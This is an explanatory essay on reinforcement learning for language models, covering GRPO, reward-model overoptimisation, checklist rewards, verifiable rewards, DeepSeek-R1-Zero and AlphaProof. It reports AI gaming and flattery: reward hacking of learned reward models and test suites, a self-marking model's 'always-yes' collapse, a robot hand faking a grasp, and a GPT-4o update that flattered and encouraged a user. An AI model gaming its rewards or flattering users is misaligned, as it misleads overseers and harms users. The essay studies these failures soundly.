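At a success rate of one in a thousand, the model would write 512 answers per update and learn from, on average, one question every two updates. It would need about 693 attempts at a question to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. When only one of 16 attempts succeeds, GRPO gives it a large weight, about +3.9, compared with −0.26 for each failure.

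R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times on average, making about 26 attempts at each. If its success rate on a question were one in a thousand, it would have a 2.5% chance of ever answering that question correctly during training. To get better at such questions, the model mostly has to learn from easier ones. This can work because the same network answers every question, so a habit such as checking a calculation can carry over from one to another.

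R1-Zero had plenty of easier questions to learn from. Before any reinforcement learning, its pretrained model solved 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 round of AIME, an American competition for strong school students, on a single attempt. Developers can also select questions that the current model sometimes solves. This keeps p away from 0 and 1, as playing a matched opponent does in Go.

### Tree search on text

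AlphaZero learned by imitating the results of its own search, which requires known transitions and the ability to return freely to earlier states. Text generation meets both requirements. DeepSeek tried a similar tree search while developing R1 but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, repeats the two reasons DeepSeek gave for doing so.

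One difficulty in using AlphaZero's kind of search for text was the number of possible continuations. AlphaZero had at most a few hundred moves to consider in a Go position, while a text can continue with any of 100,000 tokens at each step. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from each point, but this could leave the model stuck with the best of a few mediocre continuations.

The other problem was the value function, which estimates how promising an unfinished answer is. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model whose estimates were detailed enough. An unfinished proof may look excellent despite a false step, or look clumsy when it is nearly complete. If the estimates are poor, the search chooses no better than the language model would alone, and the language model gains nothing by imitating it.

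Go programs once had no good value function either. Plaat describes how some of them judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and counting the wins. In 2003, Bouzy and Helmstetter found that this method alone produced fairly reasonable play. In 2006, researchers combined it with tree search, which led to a breakthrough. For judging text, endings written by a pretrained model are informative, though random ones would be useless. Choshen and colleagues used such endings in translation, scoring a partial sentence by averaging the BLEU scores of the system's completions.

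Judging a long answer at intermediate points by having the model finish it repeatedly from each one takes a lot of computation. Suppose a developer does this at 64 points in a 16,384-token answer, with 16 completions from each point. The remaining text averages about 8,200 tokens, so the model would write about 8.4 million tokens to evaluate one answer, 512 times the answer's length.

*DeepSearch* (2025) makes the tree smaller by treating a passage of 256 tokens as one move. An answer of 16,384 tokens then has at most 64 moves, fewer than a typical game of chess. *DeepSearch* also tested passages of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer passages made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution, and 256 tokens gave the best balance. The search runs during training, so the model can learn from the solutions the search finds. Work on tree search for text therefore continued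 after DeepSeek's failure, which came from early attempts within one project. DeepSeek did not present those attempts as a controlled test of the idea.

### Starting from a partial solution

Developers can also use resets without building a tree. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a group of 16 attempts is useful less than 2% of the time. If the developer supplies the first seven steps, the model has three left and succeeds one time in eight, which raises the chance of a useful group to 88%. As the model improves, the developer can supply six steps, then five, until the model starts from the question alone.

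The simulated robot arm that fitted a ring over a peg learned in much the same way. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The method reveals the beginning of a known solution and adjusts how much it shows based on how well the model is doing on that problem.

The method only works on problems that a person or another model has already solved, because it needs an existing solution. It is easier to use in text than in robotics because a written solution contains every intermediate situation, and the model can start from any of them.

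### New abilities or better use of old ones?

If a model can learn only from successes it already sometimes achieves, reinforcement learning might never teach it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after training on automatic checks. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

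The number of attempts matters. Suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves A 80% of the time and never solves B.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40% | 50% |

The figures are averages over the two problems. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but the original can solve more problems given enough attempts.

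Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every area they tested. The trained models did better with one attempt, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points, but the original models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. Given 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after. In another experiment, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate with 256 attempts fell steadily.

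A model can guess a numerical answer if it has enough attempts, so the team read the original model's reasoning for the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a full set of tests is very hard to pass by guessing.

The team also found that the original model would have been likely to write the trained model's answers, which suggests that training had mostly made existing lines of reasoning more common. This check used only two problems, with each model writing 16 answers per problem. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave nearly the same results, which fits Yao's view that the algorithm matters less than the starting policy.

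Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, did raise the success rate at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning doesn't. But the stronger model in this comparison, DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, so some of the smaller model's gains may have come from that training.

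The conclusion also depends on how many attempts a model gets before it counts as unable to solve a problem. With enough attempts, even a program that picks tokens at random would solve every problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. By that standard AlphaZero learned nothing new either, since its random starting policy could in principle have played any of its later games, with odds of around one in 10³⁶⁰. The result for language models is more interesting because the original models caught up with the trained ones within about 1,000 attempts, which is a practical number for a developer to run. But a correct solution among hundreds of wrong ones is of little use to a person who asks once and can't check the answer.

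Another reply is that the models hadn't trained for long enough. One of the programming models in the study had trained for 832 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. The ProRL project at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and reported gains even on some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it made. The group calculation makes this plausible, because once training on easier problems has raised the success rate on a harder one from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the model can start to learn from the harder one directly. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result.

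Work from 2026 has looked more closely at why training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often an update teaches the model something but misses a rare correct method. If the model succeeds with probability p, and uses the rare method successfully with probability τ, the chance of this is

$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

Suppose the model solves a problem half the time and uses the rare method in 1% of its attempts. With 2 attempts per group, the chance that the model learns from a group that doesn't include the rare method is 49%, because the model learns nothing from many groups. The chance rises to 92% with 8 attempts, then falls to 72% with 32 and 8% with 256. Groups of moderate size, which are common because larger ones need more computation, are therefore the most likely to strengthen the usual method without strengthening the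 rare one. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, making the usual method more likely can make the rare one less likely, even though it works.

As a remedy, Plyusov and colleagues give less weight to questions the model already answers well. With groups of 8, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate over 256 attempts at mathematics problems from 64.1% to 70.3%, without extra computation. Because the comparison is with ordinary GRPO, it shows that developers can reduce the narrowing, but not that the model exceeded what it could do before training. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) score several answers together and multiply their average reward by a measure of how varied their strategies are. A failed attempt can then earn a positive weight if it tries a different strategy. They report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on mathematics tests.

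*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if training follows a curriculum. That would fit how group sampling works, since a well-chosen order of problems can keep the success rate in the range where a group of attempts is useful for training. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured therefore seems to depend at least partly on the number of attempts, the choice of problems and the length of training, all of which a developer can change.

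## What is lost when human judgement replaces a win condition?

A program can check the answers to the mathematics and coding problems that Yue and colleagues used. A summary, a poem or a letter to a landlord has no answer key, so developers rely on people's opinions. Because people can't read every answer a model writes during training, RLHF uses a limited number of human judgements to build a reward model, which scores everything else. Episodes can still be scored quickly, but the reward is no longer exact.

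### From comparisons to a score

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons, turns two of these numbers into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y)\, -\, r(x,y'))}}$$

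Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are the answers. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Suppose the model gives 0.2 to the answer a person chose and 1.2 to the one they rejected. The formula then gives the person's choice a probability of 27%, so training pushes the first score up and the second down with a strength of 0.73. If the scores were reversed, the strength would be 0.27.

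The formula puts all answers on a single scale, which hides disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted scores differ by about 0.4. A policy that only maximises the score will write A for everyone, including the 40% who prefer B.

The policy then trains against the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity it maximises as

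$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, π_ref. Each answer the policy now writes has become some number of times more likely since the start, and the divergence, D_KL, is the average logarithm of that number. A divergence of 6 means that a typical answer is about 400 times as likely as it was. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is then 0.6 points of reward.

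AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games, and the rules of chess scored every one correctly. For InstructGPT in 2022, people ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts. A reward model trained on these rankings could score answers for as many episodes as OpenAI wanted, but every score was extrapolated from the same human choices. As a policy improves, its answers also become less like the ones people compared.

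### A model in place of people

To find out how much harm this does, researchers would need people to judge a policy's answers again and again during training, which would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a model in place of the people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They called it the "gold" model.
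2. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model picked the better one in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained new reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold score.

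They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself never changes. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a penalty for drifting. For best-of-n, the divergence from the starting policy follows directly from n:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, using d for the square root of the divergence:

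$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast R rises early on, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both coefficients depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the results are:

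| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,400, even though the proxy scores the chosen answer higher.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at

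$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.48, when d = e², or about 7.4. The divergence there is d², or about 55. At about d = 20, the gain is back to zero. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, so a developer can't infer much about a safe divergence for one method from the other. A developer who watches only the proxy's score during training can't tell when the model has passed the peak, because that score keeps rising.

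The best-of-n curve is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose its formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They picked the reinforcement learning formula after trying several, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

### Why quality falls

Noise in the proxy can explain why the true gain is smaller than the apparent one. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above the mean will then, on average, be only one point above it in true quality, because error accounts for the other point. Choosing a higher-scoring answer would still improve quality on average, so noise of this kind can't explain why quality would fall.

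Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly happens because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the comparison data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this explanation if they are more reliable on unfamiliar answers. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not.

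One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A single riddle is much noisier than the averages behind the curves, but it shows that the gold model also scores some answers strangely, so a policy trained on real human choices might go wrong earlier or later than these curves suggest.

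The penalty for drifting is popular, but in these experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the settings. Collecting new comparisons during training may work better. If a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds and fits a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.48 to about 3.5. This assumes every round goes as well as the first, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

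### What later work added

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the human comparisons, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's choices between answers.

Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that the gain in true quality, Δ, can't exceed

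$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The quality of answers follows a bell curve with spread σ. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Nothing is known about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the average.

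The possible gain grows with the square root of a logarithm, so going from 30,000 comparisons to 30 million would raise it by only about 29%, ignoring p. The formula also suggests letting the policy drift until K is close to ln(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root-of-a-logarithm rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. These tests used best-of-n and a related way of reweighting the starting policy's answers, so they don't show that policy-gradient training follows the rule. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality, so developers who collect fresh comparisons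 from an improving policy may do better than the limit.

Lambert's *Lecture 9* presents an update to GPT-4o as a case of overoptimisation in a real product. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later. The updated model agreed with nearly anything users told it. When one user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it encouraged them. Lambert notes that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's own measures. Expert testers had said the model felt off, but none of the tests before release measured flattery.

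### Accurate scores that teach little

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two answers in the right order. A perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly. Suppose the correct ranking of three answers is A, B, C, and one reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 while another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly. Subtracting the average score leaves A with a training weight of +0.4 under the first model and +0.01 under the second, so the second pushes the policy towards A only a fortieth as strongly.

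Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the spread of the scores over answers the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on the training time is ten times longer, and the formula for the limit doesn't include accuracy.

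The experiment testing this used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and again treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of data, and all the scores were put on a common scale. A sixth reward model used the true scores with the gaps between them shrunk but their order unchanged.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
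|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| True scores | 0.26 | 100% |
| True scores with the gaps squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even the true scores did worse than one of the proxies. The proxies' advantage disappeared with longer training, because true quality levelled off sooner under them and could start to fall, so accuracy matters more the longer training goes on.

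After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only seven reward signals, and the squeezed one was designed to be accurate and unhelpful. The proof doesn't depend on the sample, but it assumes very small training steps and exact gradients.

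The variance in reward depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that clearly separates a weak policy's answers may give a stronger policy's answers nearly equal scores. In experiments with several language models, the best reward model differed between policies, so a single ranking of reward models can be misleading. GRPO partly compensates for small gaps between scores by dividing them by the spread of scores within each group, but this also magnifies the reward model's errors.

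Self-play in Go avoids the problem, because wins and losses are as far apart as the scale allows and both stay common.

### Is human preference the wrong goal?

In an August 2024 post quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, Karpathy argued that RLHF is "just barely" reinforcement learning. He imagined training AlphaGo the same way. People would choose the Go position they liked better from each pair, a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the program would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. A position that looks good may not be winning. Worse, the program would soon find absurd positions that happened to score well. Karpathy had seen language models do the equivalent by answering many prompts with "The the the the the the", and he concluded that developers had to stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

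Karpathy still considered RLHF useful, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Few people can write a good poem about paperclips, but most can pick the best of several. A model trained on people's choices can therefore learn to write better than they can.

According to the same post, nobody had yet convincingly achieved real reinforcement learning for language models in an open domain, and it was unclear how to give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke, answering a vague question about installing software or rewriting Java code in Python. RLVR has since solved part of this problem, because a developer can check the rewritten code by running tests on it, but there is still no such check for the joke or the summary.

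David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, object that people usually rate an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, a more basic problem than the reward model's errors. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they call this kind of rating a "prejudgement". A model trained on these ratings can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world, such as exam results for a language tutor, or sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant.

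TD-Gammon was trained on wins and losses in backgammon, and it learned a quieter opening move than slotting, which experts favoured at the time. A reward model fitted to those experts' choices would have marked the quieter move down, and the program would probably have learned to slot as they did.

Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, human opinion would remain the final measure, but people would give it after seeing the result. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging, while someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted is giving a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine measurements to suit each user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could correct the network over time.

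Grounded rewards can also differ from what we want. Silver and Sutton list likes, sales and profit among the possible signals. A "like" is a real consequence of an answer, but flattery can earn one. A tutor rewarded for exam results might teach only what is in the exam. Go doesn't have this problem because winning is all the player wants.

The case for preferences is strongest in writing, where pleasing the reader is often the goal. Lambert argues that style is a large part of what people value, in reply to critics who dismiss RLHF as "just style transfer". A new book, for example, can become a bestseller by retelling known stories well. Making a model more enjoyable to use would be a real benefit even if RLHF did nothing else. Lambert also thinks Meta's Llama 3 models rated highly in Arena, where the public compares anonymous answers, partly because of their livelier personality.

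This reply doesn't make the reward exact, even for a poem. The reward model only approximates the choices of the people who supplied the comparisons, who may not share the reader's taste and may judge too quickly. Lambert suggests that RLHF makes answers longer because long answers seem thorough and trustworthy to someone in a hurry. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

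Someone who asks for advice, unlike someone who asks for a poem, wants something beyond the answer itself. A tenant may prefer the angrier of two letters to a landlord, even if the politer one would get the repair done sooner. The tenant's preference is a good target for the letter's tone, but only the landlord's response can show whether the letter worked.

### Checklists marked by a model

Many requests have no single right answer but contain requirements that someone could check one at a time. Developers can list these in a checklist or rubric and have a language model mark each item. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and never use the word "travel". An answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give it nothing.

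Partial credit makes reward easier to reach. If a model meets each of five requirements half the time, independently, it meets all five about 3% of the time. If only answers that meet all five earn reward, a group of 16 answers contains no success about 60% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from that group. With partial credit, nearly every group contains answers with different scores.

Marking items separately can also reduce noise. A single yes-or-no judgement has a variance of up to 1/4. Averaging K judgements with independent errors reduces this to at most

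$$\frac{1}{4K}$$

The benefit is smaller if the marker makes the same mistake on several items. Partial credit also rewards incomplete answers. A recipe that meets nine of ten requirements earns 0.9, even if the one it misses is to leave out nuts for someone with an allergy.

The team at Cohere tested checklists on instructions that a program can also check, such as word limits and required keywords, so they could measure how much is lost when a model judges the answers instead of a program. DeepSeek R1 wrote the checklists, one of OpenAI's open models marked the answers, and the team used GRPO to train a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The scores are from IFEval, a test of whether a model follows such instructions.

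| Reward used in training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.9 |
| Checklist, marked by a 20-billion-parameter model | 84.2 |
| Checklist, marked by a 120-billion-parameter model | 85.0 |
| Exact check by a program | 88.9 |

The checklist with the larger marker produced about three-quarters as much improvement as the exact check. Both the marker and the checklist affected the result. In shorter runs, using the untrained starting model as the marker produced no improvement. With the 20-billion-parameter marker, the score was 75.1 using checklists written by the starting model, 82.4 using checklists written by DeepSeek R1, and 85.9 using the true list of requirements.

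Dash and colleagues also compared the smaller marker's decisions with the program's. The marker accepted only 48% of correct answers when it judged them whole, but it recognised 87% of the requirements that answers had met when it judged each requirement separately. It also passed 28% of the requirements that answers had failed, so a policy could still receive plenty of reward for requirements it hadn't met.

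These results are encouraging for tasks that consist of clear requirements, but they are weaker evidence for essays or advice. A checklist can include whether an essay addresses the main objection, but the marker needs good judgement to decide that, and an essay can pass every item and still be dull. The experiment also can't show how well a checklist captures quality that nobody knows how to list, because a program could check all of the experiment's requirements.

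### Models that mark their own answers

Using the same network to write and mark answers removes the need for a second model, but it also makes it easy for training to raise the reward without improving the answers. Suppose an answer meets two requirements out of four and earns 0.5. Training could raise this to 1 by making the network write a better answer or by making it mark every requirement as met, and the same parameters control both. This can't happen in Go, because changing a program's parameters doesn't change the rules that decide who won.

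When Dash and colleagues trained a model this way without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. They call the failure "always-yes collapse". They then added four safeguards:

- The model also trains as a marker, on examples with known correct marks.
- It trains on its own recent answers too, but only on items where repeated marking gave a clear result.
- It marks each item several times, which reduces noise.
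- A penalty discourages "yes" marks on answers that failed overall.

All four together prevented the collapse and raised the score by about 3 points, to 77.0, after 100 steps. Training with the 120-billion-parameter marker raised it by 11 points, but over 500 steps. The examples with known marks came from outside the model, so it didn't improve entirely on its own judgement. Setting the penalty too high reduced the gain because the model then withheld "yes" marks from good answers.

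### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

If exact rewards work better than judged ones, AI should improve faster on tasks that a program can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and accept that it has made rapid progress where success is easy to verify, but they have doubts about long, messy projects such as open-ended research. In the first results from their testing project, CRUX, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

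One round of rejections is evidence that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which would help show whether it is. Progress on open-ended tasks is also harder to measure, for the same reason it is harder to reward. Around 2024, according to Lambert, researchers often announced small models that beat much larger ones on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, but many of these small models did poorly in general use. AlpacaEval later added a correction for length because longer answers had been winning too easily.

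The checklist experiment measured the effect of a judged reward more directly. Replacing the program's check with a model's judgement lowered the final score by about 4 points, with the same starting model and the same kind of instructions. The loss is probably larger for research, where even experts disagree about quality. But producing a research paper also takes much longer and requires many more decisions than solving a set problem, so we can't tell from the rejected papers how much of the gap is due to the lack of an exact reward.

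## How far do automatic checks restore a win condition?

A program can settle some questions about a text as firmly as the rules of Go settle who won a game. It can compare a number with the right answer, run code, or check a formal proof line by line. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of a reward model. But each check covers only part of what a user cares about, and a policy makes so many attempts during training that it may well find outputs that pass the check without giving the user what they want.

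### What the three main checks cover

A program extracts the model's final answer, often from a marked box, and compares it with the one in an answer key. It ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument, and on a multiple-choice question with four options a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The program may also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors. When a rule-based checker accepts an answer in mathematics, it is right at least 99% of the time, but on average these checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. In general science they accept 35% to 58%.

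*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find such errors without human judgment. An auditor rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning, so any checker that rejects the new version has made a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report one audit of rewritten answers in which four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

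A test suite runs the model's code on chosen inputs, so it shows only that the code handles those inputs. If the tests for a leap-year function try only 2023 and 2024, they will pass a program that ignores the rule about centuries. When researchers gave HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by as much as 29%. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Tests can also be too strict. In the same study, 62% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected the correct repair.

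A proof checker such as Lean checks the whole argument, so a lucky guess or an untested case can't pass. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. If a mistranslated theorem begins "for every number greater than 5 and less than 3", any conclusion follows, because there is no such number. An audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements like this one and statements that nobody could prove.

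Developers can write checks for other tasks too, if checking is easier than solving. A Sudoku is hard to fill in, but a short program can check the finished grid. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write puzzle generators, each with a checker, and kept 418 after filtering. Training on these puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 65.9 to 75.2. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 9.8 to 14.0, although the training data included no ordinary mathematics problems.

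### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of RLVR came from DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer or working code and one for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. DeepSeek set no other conditions on the reasoning. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in long training runs.

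R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. It reached 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was taken as final. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. It was given no examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning, but its pretraining data probably contained similar reasoning, since it included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

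R1, the version for the public, also learned from written examples and, late in training, from reward models.

| Test | What it measures | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming, rating | 1444 | 2029 |
| IFEval | Following instructions, % | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | How often a model prefers its answers, % | 24.7 | 87.6 |

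Exact checks alone produced nearly all of R1's ability in competition mathematics, but did little to make its answers pleasant to read. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

DeepSeek also left proofs out of the mathematics data because their correctness was hard to determine. The answer to each of the 26,000 mathematics questions was a number, an expression or an equation, so a faulty derivation earned the same reward as a valid one if it reached the same answer.

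### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trains on whole proofs and resembles a board game more closely than any other system described here. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat Lean as the environment. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a "tactic", a short command that transforms a goal or splits it into several. Lean carries out the command or rejects it as invalid. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

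AlphaProof can save any position in a proof and return to it later, which allows a tree search much like AlphaZero's. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. DeepSeek gave up on a similar search over ordinary text, partly because it could not judge unfinished answers well. AlphaProof's unfinished proofs may be easier to judge because Lean reports exactly what is left to prove.

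Go always begins with an empty board, and self-play produces an endless supply of new positions from there. Mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a huge stock of problems in Lean, far more than people had ever written. DeepMind produced them in stages:

1. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model on the results.
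2. The model translated problems that already had a correct Lean version. AlphaProof tried to prove that the new version was equivalent to the correct one, and each success became another training example. This eventually produced about 70,000 examples.
3. The improved model turned roughly 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem.
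4. During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof received these statements with an instruction, chosen at random, to prove or disprove them.

The translator correctly translated only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first attempt. A bad translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, so the reward is exact for the statement as written, even if it differs from the original problem. Translation errors matter more when someone wants the answer to a particular problem, so experts translated the test problems by hand.

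AlphaProof has no opponent, but a component called the "matchmaker" chooses its problems and keeps their difficulty close to the learner's level, much as an evenly matched opponent would. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof proves on only some attempts, and gives lower priority to those AlphaProof always or never proves. AlphaProof could also earn rewards from the start because its network had already learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs.

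At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. But AlphaProof took two to three days to produce each of its solutions.

### Training and search with a checker

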